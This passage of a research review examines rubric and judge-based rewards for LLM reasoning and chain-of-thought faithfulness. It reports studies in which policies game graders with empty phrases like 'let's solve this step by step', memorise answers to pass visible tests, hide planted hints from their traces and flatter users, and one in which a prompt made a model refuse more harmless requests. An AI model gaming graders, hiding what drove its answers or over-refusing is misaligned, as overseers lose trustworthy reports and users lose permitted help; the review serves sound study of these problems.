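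The most revealing test removed one section of Claude Sonnet 4.6's prompt at a time. Without the instruction to list stakeholders, the model named fewer people (a delta of −0.41), but its hedging hardly changed (−0.02). Without the instruction on uncertainty, hedging fell sharply (−0.92), while the number of people stayed about the same (+0.07). Cooper and Velásquez take this as evidence that each instruction works as intended, but the model would also produce these results if it were filling in a form. Someone who thinks harder about who is affected would normally find new things to be unsure about, such as whether the brother would come home to help, and the counts show little sign of this.

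### A loss that counts people and hedges

Cooper and Velásquez then let another model improve the prompt. For this they needed a number to minimise, and they chose

$$\ell=\max(0,\,4-\text{stakeholders})+\max(0,\,2-\text{hedges})$$

A text that names one person and has no hedges has a loss of 3 + 2 = 5. Any text with at least four stakeholders and two hedges has a loss of 0, whatever it recommends. Reply A mentions the daughter and her father and has one hedge, at the end, so its loss is 2 + 1 = 3. Reply B mentions five family members and has hedges for two kinds of uncertainty, so its loss is 0, the lowest possible.

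In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the current prompt and ten of the resulting texts with their counts, wrote a diagnosis, and rewrote the prompt. The original prompt's average loss on the first batch was already 0.1, which left little to improve, but the rewritten prompts still went further. One set a minimum of five stakeholders. The other set a minimum of six, required an uncertainty for each, and included the advice that a person in the background or a future generation is "almost always relevant". With the second prompt, Grok named 7.8 stakeholders on average, up from 5.0, in slightly shorter texts. The loss doesn't distinguish between useful and unhelpful additions, so in the daughter's case a sixth stakeholder might be a neighbour who would have noticed smoke or merely her hypothetical grandchildren.

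The counts also depended on which model was the judge. On texts that Claude Haiku wrote with the first rewritten prompt, Claude Haiku counted 0.8 more stakeholders per text than Grok did. With the second prompt, which was developed with Grok as the judge, the gap was 0.46.

Prompting produced all of these effects without changing the models' parameters, so the effects end when the prompt is removed. But a developer could use the same two counts as a reward, and GRPO would then make such text more likely without any instruction. Policies trained on rubrics tend to meet the criteria that reward mentioning things.

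### What happened to the recommendations

Cooper and Velásquez recorded whether a text committed to an action, but not whether the recommendations on the dilemmas got better. They also had models play three stakeholders in a dispute and vote on a compromise. Among debates that reached a vote, the vote was unanimous in 95%, but this measures only agreement among models. In a later comparison on new dilemmas, a plain step-by-step prompt produced consensus in 63% of debates and the five-part prompt in 52%, a difference that could be due to chance.

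The tests of social sycophancy, the habit of protecting a user's self-image, come closer to measuring the quality of advice. The results are encouraging, but each test used only ten prompts. On open questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user's feelings in 80% of replies under the standard instruction and 30% under the five-part prompt, the same rate as human advisors. When the user described a conflict in which other people judged them to be at fault, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing fell from 50% to 0%. Three models also became less likely to tell both sides of the same conflict that they had done nothing wrong (60–80% of cases, down from 90–100%). This result concerns the verdict itself, since the two answers contradict each other. One measure got worse, with indirect replies to open questions rising from 80% to 100%. On an older sycophancy test, nearly every score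 was zero under both prompts, so there was little room for improvement.

In the larger refusal tests, three of the four models showed no significant change. GPT-5.4 nano refused more of the dangerous requests (68%, up from 51%), but it also refused more of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous (23.6%, up from 13.6%). So the prompt did change this model's decisions, mainly by making it more cautious in general. An assistant made more cautious in this way might tell the daughter to wait whether or not waiting was right.

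### What judges take for reasoning

A judge that could detect empty deliberation would block the easy ways to earn the reward, but some judges have failed badly at this. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it, yet it kept rewarding these phrases.

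Some judges were much more vulnerable than others. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted ten such empty responses at an average rate of 66% and GPT-4o at 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. A judge trained on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong rejected nearly all the empty responses and was still accurate on real ones. Such crude tricks are probably a minor danger for current judges.

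Subtler versions are harder to remove. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases which imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think", sway judges that are themselves reasoning models. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), four general-purpose judges of research ideas were sensitive to how an idea was written and poor at telling strong ideas from weak ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges which reason before they grade resisted every bias tested, including a preference for length, better than judges which don't. These findings are compatible, because a judge can resist length and still be swayed by phrases that imitate reflection. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that stronger judges are less swayed by length and by the order of the answers, but the bias remains.

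In the study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* attributes this to a pattern the models share. Another judge of the same kind would not expose that pattern, so using several judges helps less than their agreement suggests.

Training a model against a grader can expose weaknesses that tests of finished text miss. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on competition mathematics, rewarding it only with scores from a step grader. With one grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, removed 43% of the gain in score. The problems were far too hard for the model, so it could hardly have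 earned the reward by reasoning better. A stronger model might have earned more of its reward through sound reasoning.

Another grader checked each step for mistakes. The policy soon answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and earned a perfect score. In earlier tests, rewording had barely changed this grader's scores. It had usually lowered the score when Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted, and often when they inserted a false assumption into the solution. None of those tests included a response that contained nothing that could be wrong. Advice has many sentences like that, such as "Every family is different, and only you can decide what feels right."

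## Does the written reasoning decide the conclusion?

A generic sentence like "Every family is different" cannot affect what an assistant recommends, but a specific and sensible one may not affect it either. Suppose the reasoning trace behind Reply A includes the remark that the father would still be alone at lunchtime in his daughter's house. A judge can confirm that the remark is relevant and correct, but not that the model would have recommended something else without it.

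### Faithful, plausible and useful

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the conclusion, plausible if readers find it convincing, and useful if writing it leads the model to better answers. Faithful reasoning need not be plausible or useful. A model that writes "she seems to want a yes, so I'll say yes", and says yes for that reason, has reasoned faithfully but given bad advice. If the model behind Reply A was going to advise caution from the start, its point about lunchtime is plausible but not faithful. Rubrics mostly reward plausibility, because a judge reads the text and can't observe the process that led to the answer.

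Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the definition more exact. They call the prompt *P*, the written reasoning *C* and the answer *A*. If the reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so by way of the reasoning, with no shortcut from *P* to *A*. This gives three conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The reasoning narrows down the answer, so the uncertainty that remains after reading it, *H*(*A* | *C*), is low.
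- **Completeness.** Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity.** Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A trace about the father is sufficient if a stranger who read only the trace could guess "not yet". It is incomplete if it leaves out something else in the daughter's message that also swayed the model, such as an anxious tone. It is unnecessary if the model would give the same advice with the lunchtime remark deleted or reversed. A trace can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

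### How researchers test a trace

To test completeness, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues made it widely known that traces can leave out such influences. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) credits them with showing that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seem fixed in advance. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning made these models' traces more faithful at first, but the gain levelled off before the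 traces were fully faithful.

Models vary widely in how often their reasoning traces disclose the influence of a hint. Jia and colleagues planted hints in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four judge models found an acknowledgement of the hint in 89.4% of the traces from Qwen3-8B and 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still have affected the answer. The test also detects only influences that researchers plant.

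To test whether a model's full reasoning trace is needed to reach its answer, researchers stop the model partway through, insert the marker that ends a trace and make it answer at once. If this forced answer matches the one the model gives after its full trace, the missing text was not needed to reach it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023. They also tried altering the text of the trace, and those results depended considerably on how they altered it.

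Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the numbers the model computes internally at each word. If the probe predicts correctly long before the text reaches a conclusion, the model was closer to its answer than the text suggested.

| Method | What researchers change | What they measure | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
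| Planted hint | A line in the question | Whether the trace mentions a hint that changed the answer | Influences nobody planted |
| Shortened trace | Where the reasoning stops | Whether the forced answer matches the final one | Hesitation that the forcing itself ended |
| Altered trace | Words or numbers in the reasoning | Whether the answer changes | Reasoning the model does without writing it |
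| Probe | Nothing | How early the final answer is predictable | Whether later text could still change it |

These methods don't always give the same result. When Jia and colleagues blocked two models' answers from drawing on the trace, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the other model's, even though Qwen3-8B disclosed hints more often. They conclude that this blocking test is biased and prefer other measures. Another explanation is that how often a model discloses hints is separate from how much its answers depend on the trace.

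### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues used probes and forced answers to compare easy questions with hard ones. They collected reasoning traces from two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of scientific reasoning. They also gave the text written so far to another model, the monitor, and asked it whether the model writing the text had settled on an answer.

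On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, when the monitor could not yet find a conclusion in the text. On the science questions, both started much closer to chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near 0 means that the two rose at about the same rate, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

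One recall question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to a single option from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. When the researchers stopped the model on recall questions as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

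Even when a probe predicts an answer confidently early on, that answer can still change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% before the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3. Both the text and the prediction then changed. So a trace can be mostly performative and still contain the sentence that prevents a mistake.

How easy a question is also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the largest model's answers were more predictable at the start of its reasoning than those of its smaller versions, whose reasoning seemed to affect their answers more. If this holds in general, a developer who moves to a more capable model should expect more performative text on the same questions.

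### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence at which an answer settles. They used three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, *p*. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

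$$i^*=\arg\max_{i}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

If confidence after four successive sentences were 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary would be the third sentence, where confidence rises most. Every trace has a largest rise, so finding a boundary doesn't prove that the answer settled suddenly. Better evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, where the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

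Gemma usually reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text after that point was often full of hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly changed. To test this further, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to five in either direction, then forced the model to give a new answer.

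| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer kept, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat unequal. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later numbers, the model could still use the sound reasoning before the boundary. When they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, including any text that might have corrected the errors. Altering half of the later numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text can affect the answer, at least when it contains errors. They also warn against treating this text as useless, since it might, for example, help with follow-up questions.

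Scalena and colleagues also found that the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress the difficulty of the question. The results may differ because Scalena and colleagues dropped every case the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which is where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

A broader study suggests that the task is the main influence. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step of a trace, they checked whether the model's internal activity gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement varied widely between the sets of problems but not significantly between the four main models. In 58.0% of the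 mismatches they detected, the model kept writing after its internal answer was stable. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within chance.

The 61.9% figure is rough. A trace that only lists the correct option would count as having reached it, and a model that settles on a wrong answer would count as undecided. The finding that text can be replaced without loss is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on when the trace first mentions the answer.

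Li and colleagues also asked three judge models to classify the mismatches from the text alone. The judges agreed closely with one another, but they put 82% of the cases in a different category from the one the internal measurements suggested. A process reward that relies on such a judge could easily reinforce reasoning that comes too late to affect the conclusion.

Written reasoning can still improve accuracy when it doesn't match the model's internal activity. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.3% of a set of planning problems, although its text and internal activity agreed on only a third of the steps. Across 35 combinations of model and task, reasoning tended to raise accuracy more where agreement was lower (correlation −0.42). That relationship depends heavily on the planning problems, and it is not statistically significant when Li and colleagues compare ranks instead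 of values.

### Do self-checks change the answer?

Rubrics for deliberation often reward a model for checking its own assumptions. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what such checks achieve in mathematics. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of problems, and used another model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer. They treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

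More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a careful person would do the opposite.

This seems to conflict with a claim in *Reasoning Theater* that backtracking and sudden realisations reflect real changes in the model's expected answer. Boppana and colleagues counted 0.020 signs of rethinking per step in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 in all the others. They write in their summary that such signs appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but these figures show only that the signs are about twice as common in less confident traces.

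The timing is also unclear. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this didn't hold on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the jump. The pattern also changed with the length of the window the researchers chose. Signs of reconsideration seem to mark uncertain questions, but a reader can't infer from a "wait" in the text that the answer is changing at that moment.

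The two studies are easier to reconcile if it matters when a model rethinks. Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the first complete answer, but a model can backtrack before it has one. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, models often dropped a confident early guess before the commitment boundary and almost never afterwards. Many first answers were also correct, and a check that confirms a correct answer isn't a failure.

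Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on example traces that contained between one and six possible answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on traces with six answers than on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. A judge that awards points for each self-check would mostly reward text that doesn't change the answer.

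### Moral reasoning before and after the verdict

Researchers can vary whether the reasoning comes before the choice even for moral questions, which have no answer key. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) did this with 640 trolley problems, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The models either reasoned in writing and then chose, or chose and then explained. A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, appealing to results such as the number of lives saved, and eight are deontological, appealing to duties and principles such as equal treatment.

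| Average across models | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons minus deontological share | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues say that models favour duties when they reason and consequences when they explain. The averages support a shift towards consequences in the explanations, but they don't show that models favour duties when they reason, because consequentialist reasons slightly outnumbered deontological ones there too. Deontological reasons were more common in the reasoning only for dilemmas about gender and social status.

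Reasoning first also changed the models' choices, so it was not purely for show. The change in choices is unlikely to explain the change in reasons, because models that explained afterwards saved the larger group less often yet appealed more to consequences. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses first relies on associations from its training, for instance with a person's age or status, and then constructs a justification. Their data fit this account but don't prove it. They did not alter the reasoning, so they can't tell whether the stated principles changed the choices or whether any extra writing would have done so.

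These findings come mostly from reasoning that the models wrote on request. Samway and colleagues also compared the traces of six models trained to reason at length with the requested reasoning of similar ordinary models. In five of the six pairs, the traces appealed more to consequences than the requested reasoning did. This casts doubt on the summary's suggestion that private traces lean towards duties. The finding about explanations applies more clearly to advice like Reply A, which gives its reason after the recommendation.

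### Details that should not matter

If a model's judgment depends on the considerations it writes about, an unrelated detail should not change the verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were about things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. Some questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, an unpleasant story lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by more than 30% on average.

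That number is weak evidence about current assistants, because Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model and had to answer in at most three tokens, with no room to reason. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its score, so much of the drop came from adding any text at all. The largest model in the study, GPT-4.1, showed no significant effect when it had to judge other people's behaviour. Zhu and Lazar count this work among the sceptical findings they consider overstated, but their own experiments compare rubrics and do not test irrelevant details.

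Allowing the models to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. One trace from the small model Qwen3-4B shows how reasoning can fail to filter out an irrelevant detail. After a story about a messy roommate, the model wrote that the experience "might influence their decision" and speculated that the user was in a bad mood. It was predicting what an annoyed person would do instead of considering what the person should do. If this thought did affect the choice, the trace was faithful, and a reader could see the error in the reasoning. Similarly, a complaint about a blocked drain at the start of the daughter's message should not affect the advice about her father. If it does, a trace that mentions the drain is at least more informative than one that discusses only his dignity.

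### How much of this applies to advice

There is little evidence on advice. Most of these tests use letters, numbers and forced choices because researchers need a short answer they can compare before and after a change. Even the moral questions allowed only a handful of verdicts. A choice of four options can't capture advice such as "Not yet, but find someone for lunchtime", and a model might settle early on keeping the father at home while it is still working out what help to suggest. Scalena and colleagues point out that a commitment boundary may not exist in longer tasks without a single final answer. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot use them on the closed models that most people ask for advice.

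It is therefore unclear whether answering the daughter's question is more like recalling a fact or solving a science problem. Training data includes many accounts of families facing this decision, so a model may recall a standard answer, as Reply B seems to do. But the question could also require reasoning, because the answer in Reply A depends on combining the time of the incidents with the daughter's office hours. The same model may do either at different times, and a rubric score would not show which it had done.

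### Rewarding the link

One remedy is to reward the connection between the reasoning and the recommendation directly. If a trace calls a fact decisive, a grader can change that fact and see whether the recommendation changes. Hase and Potts developed a training method based on this idea, which works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it, and then does the same for a changed version.
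2. A second model, called the simulator, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the changed version.
3. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, or gives up after ten attempts.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more probable and the unfaithful reasoning less probable.

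In symbols, the score for faithfulness is

$$F=\mathbf{1}\{g(x,r,y,x')=y'\}$$

where *x*, *r* and *y* are the original question, reasoning and answer, *x′* and *y′* are the changed question and the model's answer to it, and *g* is the simulator's prediction.

Suppose the model tells the daughter "not yet", and the deciding reason in its trace is that her father is alone at lunchtime on weekdays. A grader could send the model four changed versions of the message and compare its recommendations with what the trace implies.

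| Change to the daughter's message | What the trace implies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works from home | Move him in | Move him in | Not yet |
| The incidents happen at night | Move him in | Move him in | Not yet |
| Her teenage child is a girl | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| She first complains about a blocked drain | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| **Correct predictions** | | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

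Both models could write the same trace and earn the same points from a rubric, but only Model 1 behaves as the trace implies. Showing this takes more than one pair of replies, because a model's replies vary by chance. If Model 1 recommended the move in 2 of 20 replies to the original message and in 14 of 20 replies to a version in which the daughter works from home, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

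Reply B exposes a loophole because it would fit all four cases unchanged. A simulator could therefore predict it perfectly, and its reasoning would count as faithful. Hase and Potts partly deal with this by running another simulator that sees the answer but not the reasoning. They weight the training examples by whether seeing the reasoning helps or misleads a simulator, compared with seeing only the answer. Reply B's reasoning would not help, since the answer alone is enough to predict that nothing changes.

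### What training for faithfulness has achieved

Hase and Potts had their greatest success with planted hints. They trained gpt-oss-120b on four sets of questions about logic, everyday ethics, justice and law. The score for detecting a hint's influence, which combines the shares of affected and unaffected answers that the simulator classifies correctly, rose by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of affected answers before the training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. An earlier method, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also trains on rewritten reasoning that mentions the hint. In a direct comparison, the earlier method gained 5 points and the newer one gained 27.

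In one of the ethics questions, a woman said she had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning, and that she thought it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically considered unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still agreed with her. Training made the flattery explicit in the reasoning but did not change the verdict. Hase and Potts intended this, since their method does not specify which evidence a model should rely on.

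The changes in the daughter's case concern ordinary facts, so detecting planted hints is not enough. For these more general changes, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On everyday ethics and law, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on hints did not carry over to general changes, and it barely improved the disclosure of hints that argued against an option, raising the combined score from 53% to 57%. This weakness could matter for advice in the daughter's case, where the father's wish to stay at home is mainly a reason against moving him.

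The results also depend on how training uses the score. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning alone, without rewriting, the reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words on average and improved less on new kinds of hint. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133 words. Longer reasoning had more chances to mention the hint, so it tended to score higher, but the rewritten versions show that the extra length was unnecessary.

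Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. In their most consistent variant of GRPO, called CoT Gradient, the words of the trace contribute directly to the update but those of the answer do not. They intended this to discourage shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. They tested it in three settings:

- **Arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time.** Under ordinary training, a small model learned to follow the hints and rarely mentioned them. The variant made it mention them much more often and gave more correct answers when the hint was wrong.
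- **Repairing faulty programs.** Models learned to pass the visible tests with a list of memorised answers, and passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. The variant did not stop this cheating, but it made the plan to cheat visible in the trace.
- **Mathematics without hints in training.** When the researchers later added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often. With ordinary training the model mentioned them less and less as training went on, while with the variant the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces where the model followed it.

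These results suggest that training could realistically produce traces that disclose more of what drove an answer, with little loss of accuracy. There is less reason to expect better answers, since only the arithmetic models clearly became less dependent on bad hints. A model that recommends the move because the daughter sounds as if she wants it, and writes this in its trace, would pass the test of changed facts. Somebody still has to judge whether the reason is good, so a reward for faithfulness could supplement a rubric but not replace it.

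The test can also mark a faithful trace as unfaithful. The father would be alone at lunchtime in his daughter's house, and he also wants to stay where he is. If either reason is enough for "not yet", changing one of them leaves the recommendation the same. A trace that gives the time alone as the deciding reason then looks unfaithful, even if the model did base its recommendation on it. A grader can guard against this by changing facts together as well as separately, which takes 15 changed messages for a single question with four facts.

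## Does grading the reasoning help where answers can be checked?

If rewarding good reasoning improves conclusions anywhere, it should do so in mathematics. A judge can tell whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and an answer key shows whether the final answer is correct.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared training with these two kinds of feedback on primary-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted wrong final answers, and human raters looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers.

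| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a grader trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a grader trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding answers produced correct answers about as often as imitating worked solutions did, but with more faulty steps in the reasoning. The rates of faulty steps are rough, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

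Rewards from a grader trained on answers and from one trained on steps gave similar results. Both graders also picked the best of 96 attempts, which explains part of the lower error. The grader trained on answers agreed with human labels for steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step is easier than working out the answer. If so, rewarding answers in mathematics indirectly rewards sound steps, but they warn that this may not hold in other fields.

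*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a grader learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so five steps rated 0.9 each would give about 0.59. The grader chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and was right 78.2% of the time. A grader trained on final answers did clearly worse. On 234 newer exam questions in science and mathematics, the grader trained on steps was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on answers.

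Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it couldn't learn to exploit them. The 78.2% result therefore shows that step grades are good for choosing between solutions, but not that they are safe as a reward. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on step scores alone, the scores rose sharply while accuracy stayed below 4%.

Later work mostly tried to make step labels easier to produce. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, labels a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

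### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B with rewards for answers alone, then read its correct solutions. In one solution, the model had to find two functions. After two failed attempts, it abruptly wrote the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, tested it for *n* = 1 and declared it true for every *n*. Yuan and colleagues call this a miracle step, a jump to a correct result without a valid derivation.

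They suspect that the model has memorized the answer. When it had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had never solved with sound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found similar shortcuts on advanced science questions. Its explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that guessing and checking is always a better strategy than giving up when only the answer earns a reward.

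Yuan and colleagues replaced the reward for answers with a score for the whole solution:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, wrote a rubric for each problem. The criteria required solutions to justify each step and check the necessary conditions, but had to allow any valid method.
2. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics, from 0 to 10.
3. A small model learned to reproduce those scores.
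4. During training, this model read each of the policy's solutions from start to finish, including the answer, and its score divided by 10 became the reward.

They report the results as Pass@N, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{Pass@}N=1-(1-p)^N$$

Standard Pass@1024 counts every correct answer, while verified Pass@1024 counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also sound. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model rewarded for correct answers and 62.6% for the model rewarded according to a rubric.

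That is a large gain, but Pass@1024 can be high even when successes are very rare. A model that solves a problem soundly once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024. The rubric-trained model also did better at every smaller *N*, which matters more to someone who reads a single solution. It found more right answers as well as sounder reasoning. The reported gaps between the two versions imply that standard Pass@1024 rose from about 58% to 84%.

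Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and cases where the model ignored a necessary condition fell from 232 to 113. Solutions got longer, and errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues regard these errors as a side effect of more detailed working, which seems reasonable because more steps create more chances for small mistakes.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and verified the results, so the policy may have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly without reasoning better. To test this, human annotators checked 859 correct answers. Gemini wrongly rejected about 17% of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16% of the other model's, which gives no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model. The reward was less reliable, as 17.6% of solutions that scored 10 out of 10 had flawed reasoning. Training lasted only 200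 steps, and a longer run would give the policy more opportunity to exploit such mistakes.

### Credit for single steps

A single score for a whole solution still rewards or discourages all its steps together, whether or not each step is right. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check every step in about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a right answer, while 49.9% were right in solutions with a wrong answer.

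Half of the solutions with right answers in this sample contained at least one wrong step. This seems to contradict *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which found that models almost never reach a right answer in mathematics through invalid reasoning. The studies used different problems and models, and they probably also differed in how strictly they judged reasoning, since a solution can contain a wrong step and still be valid overall.

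In the method that Xie and colleagues propose, a judge attaches each rubric criterion to the step it concerns. A step gains points for sound practice and loses them for known errors. The method then adds two separate advantages, one for the answer and one for the step:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}+\frac{d_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(d_k)}{\operatorname{std}(d_k)}$$

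Here *r* is the score for the answer of solution *i*, and *d* is the number of rubric points for its step *k*. Suppose two of four solutions have the right answer, and one of those two makes an error in step 3 that the other three solutions avoid. That solution gets +1 for its right answer and −1.73 for the error, if the other three solutions score equally on step 3. The sum is −0.73, so training makes the words of the faulty step less likely even though the answer was right.

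This method averaged 72.5% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 69.0% when the whole solution received a single rubric score and 67.3% for the best method that rewarded only answers and format. On the AIME 2025 problems, 14 of 30 solutions had a right answer and no faulty step, compared with 10 of 29 under the single score. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

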